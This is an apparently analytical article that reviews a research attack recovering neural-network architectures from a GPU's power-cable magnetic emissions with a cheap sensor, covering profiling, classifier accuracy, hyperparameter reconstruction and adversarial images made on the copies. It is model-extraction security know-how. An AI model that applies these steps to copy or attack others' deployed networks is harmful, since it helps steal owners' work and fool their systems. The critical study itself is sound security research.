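The $3 price covers only the sensor, not the converter or the computer. Langer near-field probes like the one Batina and colleagues used cost at least $1,500, but the two kinds of sensor are not really substitutes. The Langer probe is rated for 30 megahertz to 3 gigahertz, so it can pick up single multiplications on a microcontroller but misses the slow changes in a supply cable. The DRV425 picks up only those slow changes. Batina and colleagues took readings up to about 10,000 times as fast as Maia and colleagues. The cheap sensor works because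 a step on a busy GPU can last for milliseconds, and the attacker only needs to know which step is running, not the numbers inside it.

According to Communications of the ACM, another team presented a defensive detector in 2023 that used an identical $3 sensor to recognise illicit cryptocurrency mining on 14 GPU models.

### Bandwidth or sampling rate?

Maia and colleagues write that the DRV425 has a "47kHz sampling rate", but the sensor produces a continuous voltage and so has no sampling rate. In Texas Instruments' data sheet, 47 kilohertz is the bandwidth, meaning the fastest changes in the field that the output can follow. The converter, a USB-204, sets the sampling rate. Digilent, which sells it, lists a maximum of 500,000 samples per second.

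The team probably did set the converter to about 47,000 samples per second, since they also describe the captured signals as 47 kilohertz. Their published figures fit that rate. An example trace in Maia's thesis proposal, *Harnessing Simulated Datasets with Graphs* (2021), shows 11 steps taking about 25 milliseconds, or 2.3 milliseconds each. The team's test set averages about 100 samples per step, which would last 2.1 milliseconds at 47,000 samples per second but only 0.2 milliseconds at the converter's maximum rate. One example trace doesn't prove the rate, but it makes a much higher one unlikely.

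If so, the recordings were worse than the equipment allowed. They captured frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, or 23.5 kilohertz. Faster changes show up in the recording as false slower ones, so a 40-kilohertz ripple looks like a 7-kilohertz one. The same converter could have kept everything the sensor delivered by sampling at least 94,000 times per second. A $3 sensor could therefore achieve better results than the team's.

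### What the attacker has to know and own

The attacker places the sensor, submits one batch of inputs and records one trace. They can't run code on the victim's machine, and they don't need to see the network's outputs. One attacker Maia and colleagues consider is a customer who hosts a supplier's network on their own servers. The supplier has locked the software, but the customer can physically reach the machine at any time.

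An attacker needs their own GPU for profiling, ideally the same model as the victim's and running the same framework. The researchers kept the versions of the operating system, PyTorch or TensorFlow, and NVIDIA's CUDA software constant because an update can change the signal. An attacker would have to find out or guess which versions the victim uses.

The attacker must also know the dimensions of the input, such as 224×224 pixels, but not its values. Horváth and colleagues list this attack among those that assume the attacker knows both, which overstates what the attacker needs to know.

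### Why batch size matters

A larger batch uses more of the GPU's cores, which makes the signal stronger relative to the noise. Maia and colleagues found that batches of roughly 64 to 96 images were suitable for networks whose input images are the size used in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The right batch size depends on the image size and the GPU, and the attacker can work it out on their own GPU.

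Larger batches also help by making steps last longer. The average activation in the team's tests lasted about 0.64 milliseconds, or 30 samples. If the batch contained 64 images and the time shrank in proportion, the same activation for a single image would last 10 microseconds. That is about half the gap between samples, so the sensor might miss it.

The researchers accept that their set-up fails if the victim processes only very small batches, which is a serious restriction. A car or a security camera usually has to classify each frame as it arrives, so it has little reason to process 64 at once. A busy online service may well combine many users' requests into large batches, but an outsider doesn't choose the batch size and can't easily get near the cable. The attack is best suited to someone who can submit as many images as they like to a machine in the same room.

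According to the preprint, the attacker can recover the sequence of steps without knowing the batch size, as long as the batch is large enough, but needs the batch size to estimate hyperparameters. The preprint's abstract lists only the input dimensions as known to the attacker. Maia and colleagues added the batch size in the conference abstract.

### Why input values do not

A GPU's thousands of cores work at once, so differences between individual values largely average out at the cable. Maia and colleagues checked that the signal depended instead on the type of operation, using PyTorch and TensorFlow on several GPU models.

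If values don't affect the trace, the attacker can skip training the profiling networks, because a network with random weights produces the same signal as a trained one. The attacker can therefore generate as many labelled examples as they have time to record. But if the trace doesn't depend on values, the attacker also can't recover any weights from it.

The researchers also suggest that the method would work equally well for networks that use binary, whole or real numbers. That doesn't follow, because a GPU often uses different circuits and moves different amounts of data for different number formats. These differences would change the length of each step and the strength of its signal, so the attacker would probably need new profiling traces for each format.

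### Labelling the training traces

To train the classifier, the team needed traces with each sample labelled by network step. Labelling them by hand would have taken far too long, so they used a profiler, a tool that programmers use to find slow parts of their code. PyTorch and TensorFlow both include one, and it lists every operation the GPU runs with its start and end times. The team ran each network on their own card with the profiler on and the sensor recording, then copied the labels from the list onto the trace.

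The profiler and the converter use separate clocks, however, so their timestamps can't be matched directly. Maia and colleagues borrowed a solution from film-making, where the clap of a clapperboard is both seen and heard, so an editor can use it to align picture and sound. Just before each network ran, they had the GPU fill a list with random numbers. This short burst of work produced a spike in the trace and an entry in the profiler's list, and matching the spike to the entry aligned the rest of the two recordings.

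The alignment has to be accurate, especially for short operations. An error of three samples, or 64 microseconds, would make about 1 percent of the labels wrong for a convolution that lasts 250 samples, but about 30 percent for an activation that lasts ten. The attacker needs the spike only for profiling, because during the attack there is no list of operations to match.

The training set contained 500 networks with 4 to 512 steps each, for a total of 70,933 steps. Some were versions of VGG and ResNet. The team generated the others at random from convolutions, fully connected steps and recurrent steps, combined with five activations, two kinds of pooling and an optional normalization step, which rescales the values. They chose each network's image size at random from five options between 32×32 and 224×224 pixels.

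The random networks matter because a classifier trained only on VGG and ResNet could memorize their standard layouts. It might then label a trace correctly from position alone and fail on anything new. The separate test set contained 5,708 steps and consisted mainly of 64 more random networks, most of them 30 to 50 layers deep, plus some smaller networks, some recurrent ones and four ResNets. The same generator produced the random networks in both sets, so the results apply to new combinations of familiar steps but give little evidence about networks with unfamiliar kinds of steps.

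### The classifier

A single reading is ambiguous because the same voltage might come from the middle of a pooling step or the rising edge of a convolution, and only the surrounding readings can distinguish the two. Maia and colleagues used a bidirectional long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that processes a series one value at a time while keeping a summary of what came before. One pass runs forwards through the trace and another runs backwards, so the label for each sample can depend on both earlier and later readings. This helps with steps that follow a regular order, such as an activation after a convolution.

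The classifier takes a window of 128 samples from the rescaled trace and labels each sample. The window then slides along the trace. The classifier has two bidirectional layers, each of size 128. During training, a random fifth of the values passing between the layers are set to zero. This common technique, called dropout, helps prevent a network from memorising its examples.

Hu and colleagues had also used a recurrent network to identify layers, but theirs worked on a list of GPU kernels whose starts and ends were already known. Maia and colleagues label every sample and mark a new step wherever the label changes, so they find the boundaries and types of the steps together.

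For each sample, the classifier calculates a probability for every type of step. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise the cross-entropy loss, L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where N is the number of samples and pᵢ is the probability given to the correct step for sample i. A probability of 0.9 for the correct step adds 0.11 to the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Every sample counts equally, so a convolution lasting 300 samples has ten times the influence of an activation lasting 30.

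### How many samples a step gets

With 21.3 microseconds between samples, a window of 128 samples covers 2.7 milliseconds. The step durations in the table are estimates based on the team's step counts and sample counts, assuming that both describe the same test set. The table leaves out steps that add two earlier results together, which the published step counts do not include.

| Type of step | Steps | Samples | Samples per step | Average duration |
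|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, fully connected, recurrent | 1,925 | 467,455 | 243 | 5.2 milliseconds |
| Activation | 1,808 | 54,332 | 30 | 0.64 milliseconds |
| Normalization and pooling | 1,975 | 52,160 | 26 | 0.56 milliseconds |

The average convolution is about twice as long as the window, so many windows lie entirely inside a convolution. These windows are easy to label because hardly any other step stays at a high level for so long. An average activation fills less than a quarter of a window, so the window also includes about 100 samples of neighbouring steps as context.

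Some steps were much shorter than these averages. The ReLU, tanh and sigmoid steps that Chmielewski and Weissbart timed on the Jetson Nano each took less than 45 microseconds on average. A recorder running at 47 kilohertz would take one or two samples of each, too few to distinguish them by duration. Maia and colleagues report that most of their classifier's errors came from very small steps near this sampling limit.

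### Cleaning up the labels

To turn labels into a list of steps, the team treats each run of identical labels as one step. A few wrong labels can do a lot of damage here. If one sample in the middle of a ReLU gets the label "tanh", the list contains three activations where the network has one. Maia and colleagues saw noise split activations in this way, and applied three rules to the output:

- They merged neighbouring steps of the same type.
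- They removed steps in an implausible order, such as a pooling before an activation.
- They removed any activation that lasted longer than the convolution before it.

The rules are based on how people usually design networks, and they can be wrong. The second rule treats pooling before activation as an error, but the researchers use that order in their own description of a typical layer. Both orders occur in practice, and for ReLU and max pooling (which keeps the largest number in each block) they give the same result, because the largest number in a block is still the largest after negative numbers become zero. An attacker who deleted a genuine pooling step would get the sizes of all the later layers wrong.

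The third rule is more reliable but also has exceptions. Some compact networks use 1×1 convolutions that turn, for example, 16 channels (separate grids of numbers) into 96. These convolutions do so little arithmetic that moving data to and from memory can take most of the time. The activation that follows could then take longer than the convolution, because it reads and writes 96 channels, while the convolution reads only 16 and writes 96.

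### Accuracy on the Titan V

Maia and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 96.8 percent on the Titan V. The table gives the results for each type of step, sorted by F1 score. Precision is the share of samples labeled as a type that are of that type. Recall is the share of samples of a type that are labeled correctly. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high. The last column is calculated from their sample counts.

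| Step | Precision | Recall | F1 | Samples | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 8,704 | 1.5% |
| Convolution | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 447,968 | 75.1% |
| Add | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 22,714 | 3.8% |
| Batch normalization | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.954 | 47,440 | 8.0% |
| ReLU | 0.861 | 0.967 | 0.911 | 28,512 | 4.8% |
| Fully connected | 0.901 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 10,783 | 1.8% |
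| Max pooling | 0.957 | 0.697 | 0.806 | 4,045 | 0.7% |
| Tanh | 0.773 | 0.557 | 0.648 | 4,832 | 0.8% |
| LeakyReLU | 0.732 | 0.578 | 0.646 | 9,410 | 1.6% |
| ELU | 0.464 | 0.825 | 0.594 | 2,834 | 0.5% |
| Sigmoid | 0.694 | 0.511 | 0.588 | 8,744 | 1.5% |
| Average pooling | 0.371 | 0.760 | 0.499 | 675 | 0.1% |

LeakyReLU and ELU are variants of ReLU that shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Average pooling replaces each block with its mean.

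The overall accuracy is calculated over all samples, and 75.1 percent of them come from convolutions, so a program that labelled every sample "convolution" would be 75.1 percent accurate. The classifier correctly labelled about 88 percent of the other samples. Its unweighted average F1 score across the twelve step types is 0.79.

Both ways of counting are valid. The 96.8 percent is the chance that the label is right at a random moment in the trace. But an attacker rebuilding a network needs the list of steps, where a missing 30-sample activation is as much of an error as a missing 300-sample convolution. The 0.79 is a better measure for that purpose, although it is distorted by giving average pooling the same weight as ReLU, which is far more common.

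Activations make up 9 percent of the samples but about 60 percent of the mislabelled ones (calculated from the recall figures). The classifier labelled 78 percent of activation samples correctly, but only 58 percent if ReLU is left out. Sigmoid was the worst case, with about half its samples labelled correctly. An attacker can rely on this classifier to find convolutions and can often trust it to identify ReLU, but its labels for other activations are unreliable.

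It is hard to say how many whole steps the classifier got wrong. A recall of 0.51 for sigmoid could mean that it mislabelled about half of the samples in every sigmoid step, or that it labelled about half of the sigmoid steps perfectly and the rest entirely wrong. Taking the most common label within each step would let an attacker correct many mistakes in the first case but none in the second.

Some of the scores also rest on so little data that a handful of steps can change them considerably. The 675 samples of average pooling add up to 14 milliseconds of recording. When the team repeated the test on a pair of GTX-1080 cards, average pooling had only 294 samples, and its F1 score was 0.90 instead of 0.50.

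### Why activations and pooling look alike

Maia and colleagues attribute most of the mistakes to steps that are both rare and light on computation, but the table suggests that rarity matters less. LSTM steps are slightly rarer than LeakyReLU and sigmoid steps, yet the classifier labelled over 99 percent of LSTM samples correctly. It also overused two of the rarest labels, although training on mostly convolutions should make a classifier underuse them. It labelled about twice as many samples "average pooling" as it should have, and nearly 80 percent too many "ELU".

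Memory transfer time is a better explanation. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares operations by arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte of data moved. A V100, a data-centre GPU of the same generation as the Titan V, can do 40 to 139 calculations in the time it takes to move one byte, depending on where the data is stored. If a step has a lower intensity than that, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. ReLU has an intensity of 0.25, max pooling with a 3×3 block has 2.25, and a large fully connected layer with a batch of 512 has 315. NVIDIA expects memory transfer times to generally limit the speed of activation, pooling and normalization layers.

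Memory speed therefore determines how long these steps take, whichever function they apply. The first activation in a typical ResNet processes 64 channels of 112×112 numbers per image, so a batch of 64 images contains 64 × 64 × 112 × 112, or about 51 million, numbers. Reading and writing each one as four bytes moves 411 million bytes, which takes 0.46 milliseconds at the V100's roughly 900 billion bytes per second. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid all move the same amount of data. Tanh needs more arithmetic per number, but the chip can do most of it while waiting for the next data to arrive. The three steps therefore take nearly the same time and use most of their power to move data.

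Max pooling and average pooling also read the same numbers and write the same number of results. They differ only in whether the chip compares the numbers in a block or adds them up. A sensor on the cable would have to detect that small difference against the much larger current used to move data.

The errors fit this account. Across the five activations, the classifier missed about 11,800 samples and wrongly gave an activation label to about 11,900. The two totals would be close if it mostly confused activations with one another. This evidence is indirect because the published scores do not show how often it mistook each type for another.

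Batch normalization is also limited by memory, but the classifier did well on it, probably because its position identifies it. In most modern image networks, it comes directly after a convolution and before an activation. Adding steps have a fixed place too, and they read two sets of numbers instead of one. Position doesn't help distinguish ReLU from tanh, since either can occupy the same position.

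Fully connected steps fall in between. NVIDIA's example layer, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, has an intensity of 315 at a batch size of 512 but only 1 at a batch size of one. The same calculation gives about 59 at a batch size of 64, close to the point where memory starts to limit the step. Such a layer also finishes in tens of microseconds or less on a fast card, so a small one may produce only one or two samples. Both effects could explain why the classifier missed a fifth of the fully connected samples.

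On simpler processors, attackers have had more success identifying activation functions. Horváth and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Takatoi and colleagues that used power patterns to tell sigmoid from tanh, even though the two take similar times to run. Horváth and colleagues also note that attackers usually consider only ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softmax. Maia and colleagues made their test harder by including LeakyReLU and ELU. An attacker who knew that the victim used only ReLU or sigmoid would have far fewer functions to confuse.

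The classifier can also only choose among the twelve types of step it was trained on, which don't include attention, the central operation in today's language models. Even a network built from those twelve types can produce steps the classifier hasn't seen, because many companies speed up their networks with software that merges operations, such as a fully connected step and the normalization that follows it. Maia and colleagues acknowledge that merged steps would defeat a classifier trained without them. They propose recording training traces with the optimization both on and off, which should work if the attacker has the same software, but they didn't test it.

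## Rebuilding the whole network from the classified steps

To turn a list of steps such as "convolution, batch normalization, ReLU, max pooling" into a network that can be trained, the attacker also needs each layer's hyperparameters, and the sizes of neighbouring layers have to match. Maia and colleagues first estimated each layer's hyperparameters from that layer's part of the trace, then adjusted all the estimates together until they described a valid network.

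### Estimating one layer at a time

Each estimate uses two segments of the trace: a linear step (a convolution, fully connected or recurrent step) and the step directly after it. The team cut each segment into N equal windows, averaged the readings in each, and appended the segment's duration, which gives 2N + 2 numbers for the two segments. With N = 10, there are 22 numbers, and each window holds about 24 samples of an average convolution but only three of an average activation.

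The step after the convolution helps because it processes every number the convolution produced, so its duration grows with the size of the output. That duration alone doesn't determine the output's shape, however. For example, 64 channels of 112×112 numbers and 256 channels of 56×56 both contain 802,816 numbers, so a ReLU should take about as long on either. The attacker needs the convolution's own duration and power level to tell them apart. All these durations also depend on the batch size, so the attacker has to know it at this stage.

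Maia and colleagues trained a separate neural network, or estimator, for each combination of layer type and hyperparameter. For instance, one estimates the filter size of convolutions and another their stride. Each estimator has two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons. Estimators for sizes, which can take many values, predict a number and are trained to minimise the squared error. Estimators for the other hyperparameters choose among the values that appeared in training, so one trained only on strides of 1 and 2 cannot predict a stride of 4.

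The team tested the estimators on 1,804 convolutional layers and reports an average accuracy of 96 to 97 percent.

| Hyperparameter of a convolution | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Filter size | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Input size | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Output size | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Padding | 0.965 | 0.964 |

Padding is the border of zeros that many networks add around an image so that the filter can reach its edges.

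These scores are for single hyperparameters, and a network has many. If each of the five were right 97 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right for 86 percent of layers, and every layer would be right in only about 5 percent of networks with 20 convolutions. Real errors probably cluster in the same short layers, which would make that last figure higher, but the attacker still needs some way to correct the estimates.

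The scores also leave out the number of channels, although Maia and colleagues list it among a convolution's hyperparameters. An attacker can't rebuild a network without it, because it helps determine how many weights each convolution has. A 3×3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 36,864 weights, for example, and one from 64 to 128 has twice as many. Designers often choose powers of two, so an attacker could round a rough estimate to the nearest one, but the published results don't show how accurate the estimates were.

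In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) argue against training estimators in advance, because such estimators fail on any configuration missing from their training set, and covering every configuration takes too many examples. Their attack recovers a network one layer at a time. For each layer, it records traces of the candidate configurations during the attack and keeps the configuration whose trace correlates best with the victim's. They tested it on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks in consumer and industrial devices. They removed the fan and heatsink and placed an electromagnetic probe over the chip. They report 99.91 percent accuracy on networks that included ResNet-50 and Inception V3.

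The criticism is fair for hyperparameters such as stride, which an estimator picks from a fixed set. It is weaker for sizes, because an estimator that predicts a number can produce one absent from its training data. The higher accuracy also depends on a stronger attacker. Kurian and colleagues assume that the attacker can run chosen networks on the victim's set-up, whereas the attacker in Maia and colleagues' work needs only a sensor beside the cable and one batch of inputs.

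### Making the layers fit together

The size of a convolution's output follows from its other hyperparameters:

output = ⌊(input + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s + 1⌋

p is the padding on each side, k is the filter size, s is the stride, and d is the dilation, the spacing between the positions the filter reads. Dilation is nearly always 1, which means no gaps. The half-brackets mean rounding down. For an input 224 wide, a filter of 7, padding of 3 and a stride of 2, the formula gives (224 + 6 − 6 − 1) / 2 + 1 = 112.5, which rounds down to 112.

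Independent estimates will often break this rule or disagree with each other. Trying every combination would take far too long for a deep network, so Maia and colleagues used integer programming, a method for finding the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of conditions. Their program minimises Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)², where xᵢ* is the original estimate of a hyperparameter and xᵢ is its final value. In other words, it moves the estimates as little as possible. The final values must meet five conditions:

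- Each layer's output size equals the next layer's input size. (The conference paper prints "next next layer", a slip that Maia corrects in the thesis proposal.)
- The first layer's input size equals the known size of the network's input.
- A convolution's output is no larger than its input.
- Every convolution obeys the size formula.
- Every filter size is odd.

Suppose the estimators give 63 for one layer's output size and 65 for the next layer's input size. The two must be equal, so the program finds the x that minimises (x − 63)² + (x − 65)². The sum is 2 when x is 64 and 4 when x is 63 or 65, so both sizes become 64. The size formula can confirm this result. If the first of these layers has an input of 128, a filter of 3, padding of 1 and a stride of 2, its output is 64.5 rounded down, or 64.

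The size formula multiplies the stride by the output size and the dilation by the filter size. Products of unknowns make an integer program much harder to solve, so the team fixed the stride and dilation at their estimated values. For example, with a stride of 2 and a dilation of 1, the formula becomes the linear condition 2(output − 1) ≤ input + 2p − k < 2 × output. Standard software (IBM's CPLEX) can then solve the problem easily, even with more than 1,000 hyperparameters. If these estimates were unreliable, the attacker could solve the problem once for each plausible combination of stride and dilation and keep the best fit.

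Given the known input size and every layer's filter size, padding, stride and dilation, the attacker can use the formula to calculate all the later sizes in a simple chain of convolutions. They can then check the results against the separate size estimates. In the example above, wrongly recording the stride as 1 would give an output size of 224 instead of 112, which would clearly conflict with the estimate.

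This check can miss errors that make the filter and padding both too large or both too small. With an input of 224 and a stride of 2, the output is 112 for a filter of 7 with padding of 3, a filter of 5 with padding of 2, or a filter of 3 with padding of 1. These are the usual pairings, so the attacker can distinguish them only from the trace, since a 7×7 filter requires more than five times as many multiplications per position as a 3×3 filter.

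The program can even introduce errors, because the published formula gives every hyperparameter equal weight. For example, suppose a first layer has an input of 32, a filter of 3, padding of 1 and a stride of 1, so its true output is 32. The estimators get the filter and padding right but estimate the output as 30 and the next layer's input as 31. Correcting both sizes to 32 gives a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. Changing the padding from 1 to 0 makes the output 30 and gives a squared error of only 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the program would remove the padding. Estimates from later layers would often prevent this, since those layers would have to shrink too. Measuring each error relative to the size of the quantity would also help, because an error of one is small for an image width but large for padding.

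The conditions also limit which networks the method can recover. Most architecture attacks assume square filters and a stride of 1 or 2, and Horváth and colleagues warn that one exception can make the recovery fail. They recorded traces of a 1×4 and a 2×2 filter on an input 224 wide, and the two looked nearly the same apart from a slight difference in timing. The filters need 198,016 and 198,916 multiplications, so similar traces are expected. Maia and colleagues' method would get both wrong, because one filter isn't square and neither has an odd width. It would also fail on the first layer of a typical vision transformer, which moves a 16×16 filter 16 positions at a time.

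Decoders, which turn a compact description back into an image, break the rule that outputs can't be larger than inputs. Maia and colleagues suggest reversing the rule for a network's decoding half, but the attacker would first have to find where that half begins. They left this to future work.

Branches are also hard to reconstruct, because the trace from the power cable shows that the GPU added two earlier results but not which two. For a ResNet, an attacker can fill in the connection from the standard design. The memory addresses that Hu and colleagues used in *DeepSniffer* reveal such connections directly. Maia and colleagues state that their method doesn't handle networks with intricate branching.

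### How many networks came out right

Maia and colleagues compared the recovered list of steps with the true one using the normalized edit distance, which is the fewest additions, removals and replacements needed to correct the list, divided by the true number of steps. Hu and colleagues used the same error rate but counted layers instead of steps. Suppose the network runs convolution, normalization, ReLU and pooling, and the attacker's list has an extra tanh before the ReLU. Correcting the list takes one removal, so the distance is 1/4.

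The recovered list matched exactly for 40 of the 64 test networks. The average distance over all 64 was 0.118. Since the exact matches have a distance of zero, the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, which means about 31 corrections on a network of 100 steps. The method therefore tended either to get the list completely right or to make many mistakes, which can't be seen from the overall average. An attacker who doesn't know the true network can't easily tell which has happened.

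An exact match doesn't mean the hyperparameters are right, because the edit distance only compares types of steps. Maia and colleagues don't report how many of the 64 networks were correct in every respect.

To show how much such errors matter, the researchers made four versions of AlexNet with some steps randomly changed. They trained each on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten categories.

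| Steps changed | Normalised edit distance | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 82.2% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 81.1% |
| 2 (two versions) | 0.11 | 80.6% and 80.8% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 77.1% |

Accuracy falls only slightly as the distance grows. A network with more than a quarter of its steps wrong lost five percentage points, so a rebuilt network that classifies images well may still differ a great deal from the original.

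### What a retrained copy proves

Maia and colleagues nevertheless regard classification accuracy as the ultimate test of a reconstruction. They rebuilt seven well-known networks from traces recorded on four GPUs, then trained the copies from scratch on CIFAR-10, with the same training images and number of epochs as the originals. The table shows how many percentage points more or less accurate each copy was than its original.

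| Network | Accuracy of original | Titan V copy | Titan X copy | GTX 1080 copy | GTX 960 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.03% | +0.58 | +0.60 | −0.57 | −0.73 |
| VGG-16 | 90.95% | +0.13 | +0.08 | −1.62 | −0.17 |
| AlexNet | 81.68% | +3.58 | +3.43 | +3.59 | +3.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.77% | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.73 |
| ResNet-34 | 92.21% | +0.07 | +0.74 | −1.40 | +0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.89% | +0.91 | +1.08 | +0.31 | +0.40 |
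| ResNet-101 | 91.58% | +0.33 | +0.27 | −0.21 | +0.14 |

No copy is more than 1.7 points less accurate than its original. However, the six VGG and ResNet originals are all within four points of one another in accuracy. If the method had mistaken a ResNet-101 for a ResNet-18, the copy would have been about a point more accurate than the original and would have counted as a success. Anyone with the training images could get similar results by training a standard network on them, without using the sensor.

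AlexNet is the only network whose copies clearly differ from the original in score, and all four score more than three points higher. This is unlikely to be chance, because the unaltered AlexNet scored 82.2 percent in the edit-distance test, close to its 81.68 percent here. The copies probably differ from the original in some way that helped, and a lack of dropout is a plausible candidate. AlexNet's standard design uses dropout during training, but dropout does nothing when the finished network runs, so it doesn't show up in the trace and a copy would lack it. AlexNet is also the only one of the seven networks outside the VGG and ResNet families, both of which appeared in the classifier's training set.

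The results were similar on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. A rebuilt ResNet-18 was 64.6 percent accurate, compared with 64.1 percent for the original, and a rebuilt ResNet-50 was 61.8 percent accurate, compared with 62.6 percent for the original. These designs normally reach about 70 and 76 percent, so the team probably trained the originals and the copies only briefly.

For ImageNet, Maia and colleagues also compared the predictions of the original and copied networks using the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every category. It was 2.39 for ResNet-18 and 4.85 for ResNet-50. They call these values small, but if they are averages per image in the usual units, they are large, because a copy that gave all 1,000 categories equal probability would score at most 6.9.

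In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why a copy's accuracy can differ from its fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, while fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the original's mistakes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), still defines fidelity as closeness to the target model.

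Jagielski and colleagues measured how much fidelity an attacker loses by retraining. They repeatedly trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks agreed on 93.4 percent of test images, but on only 67.1 percent of images altered to mislead a classifier. When they also fixed the starting weights and order, agreement on the test images rose only to 93.7 percent, because GPU arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. The percentages apply to one small dataset, but the same sources of variation affect training in general, so training the same architecture on the same data doesn't reproduce the same network.

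The copies made by Maia and colleagues therefore show that the recovered architectures can be trained and work about as well as the originals. They don't show that an attacker can steal a working network. The attack recovered no weights, and the team supplied the training data that a real attacker would have to find elsewhere. (Later attacks did extract weights from a GPU's emissions, as Horvath and colleagues note in *Kraken*.)

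An attacker who can also see the victim network's outputs could use them in place of labelled data. Jagielski and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, without a side channel. They had the training images but no labels, so they used the victim network to classify 4,000 of the images. The copy they trained was 93.3 percent accurate, compared with 95.75 percent for the victim. Such an attacker doesn't strictly need to know the architecture, but *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing it raises fidelity.

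The architecture alone can still be valuable. Jagielski and colleagues say that finding a good design and training method often costs more than the final training run. A competitor with suitable data of its own could save that expense. Horváth and colleagues point out that if the victim used publicly available weights, an attacker who recognised the architecture could download them. They nonetheless consider the weights the most valuable part of a network, because an attacker who has them can copy the network exactly without any training.

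### Adversarial images made on the copies

Maia and colleagues also tested whether a rebuilt network helps an attacker fool the original. They altered CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the rebuilt network's error, while keeping the pixel's total change below a limit. The limit was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. They ran the original on the altered images and counted how often it misclassified them in 5,000 attempts per test.

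The table compares three kinds of copy, all trained on CIFAR-10: networks rebuilt from traces on four GPUs, a network with the victim's exact architecture, and the most successful of the other five standard architectures.

| Victim | Rebuilt from traces | Victim's exact architecture | Best other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.9–98.6% | 97.7% | 97.2% (ResNet-34) |
| ResNet-34 | 90.9–93.7% | 92.5% | 90.7% (ResNet-18) |
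| ResNet-101 | 84.5–91.3% | 93.0% | 82.3% (ResNet-34) |
| VGG-11 | 61.9–64.7% | 60.2% | 54.0% (ResNet-101) |
| VGG-16 | 55.2–77.4% | 74.3% | 86.6% (ResNet-18) |
| AlexNet | 56.8–68.4% | 62.7% | 40.0% (VGG-11) |

The rebuilt networks generally did about as well as networks with the victim's exact architecture, and Maia and colleagues conclude that the side channel gives the attacker nearly the same advantage as knowing the architecture. But that advantage is often small for common networks. An attacker who had no trace and guessed ResNet-18 would fool ResNet-34 in 90.7 percent of cases and VGG-16 in 86.6 percent. None of the rebuilt networks fooled VGG-16 as often.

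The copy of VGG-16 made from the GTX 1080 had an error that barely showed in its accuracy. The copy was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the original, but images altered using it fooled the original just 55.2 percent of the time, compared with at least 72.6 percent for the copies from the other GPUs.

The better evidence comes from a smaller experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Maia and colleagues downloaded four little-used networks that were not in their training set, two convolutional and two fully connected, and rebuilt them from GTX 1080 traces. Images altered using the rebuilt networks fooled the originals between 80.2 and 99.9 percent of the time. For one of the convolutional networks, images made with the rebuilt version fooled the original 87.8 percent of the time, while images made with the other three architectures fooled it at most 23.9 percent of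 the time. An attacker could hardly have guessed that network's architecture, so the trace made the attack more effective in this case.

To rebuild the fully connected MNIST network, Maia and colleagues must have estimated the sizes of its layers. Kurian and colleagues write that they recovered the hyperparameters of convolutional layers only, but only the published accuracy scores are limited to convolutions.

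### Moving to another GPU

An attacker normally can't record profiling traces on the victim's own card, so Maia and colleagues trained the classifier on traces from one GTX 1080 and tested it on traces from another, in a machine with a different processor and memory. The classifier labelled 94.5 percent of the samples correctly, compared with 96.8 percent on the Titan V. The score was lower because convolutions, which the classifier rarely missed on either card, made up only 51 percent of the GTX 1080 samples but 75 percent of the Titan V samples. For all other steps, the classifier was right about 90 percent of the time on the second GTX 1080 and 88 percent on the Titan V. Switching to another card of the same model therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy, although the team tested only one pair and didn't repeat the hyperparameter stage across the two cards.

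They also considered an attacker who doesn't know which GPU model the victim uses. For each of six cards, they trained one classifier on the other five and another on all six.

| Victim's card | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% |
| MSI GTX 1060 | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| MSI GTX 1070 | 83.4% | 93.4% |
| MSI GTX 1080 | 87.1% | 91.7% |
| EVGA GTX 1080 | 93.2% | 95.8% |
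| GTX 1080 | 93.9% | 95.2% |

Three of the six cards are versions of the GTX 1080, so leaving one out still left two similar cards in the training set. The other three cards are a better test of an unfamiliar GPU model, and accuracy on them was between 61 and 83 percent. The lowest figure, 61.3 percent, was for the GTX 960, the only card from an older generation. That is probably too low to be useful for rebuilding a network, since labelling every sample "convolution" would have scored 51 percent in the test with two GTX 1080 cards.

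Including the victim's GPU model in the training set raised accuracy to between 88.6 and 96.5 percent. An attacker who is unsure of the GPU model can therefore profile every plausible card and train one classifier on all of them, but would have to buy or borrow the cards. All six GPUs tested were consumer cards released in 2015 or 2016, and data-centre GPUs may behave differently.

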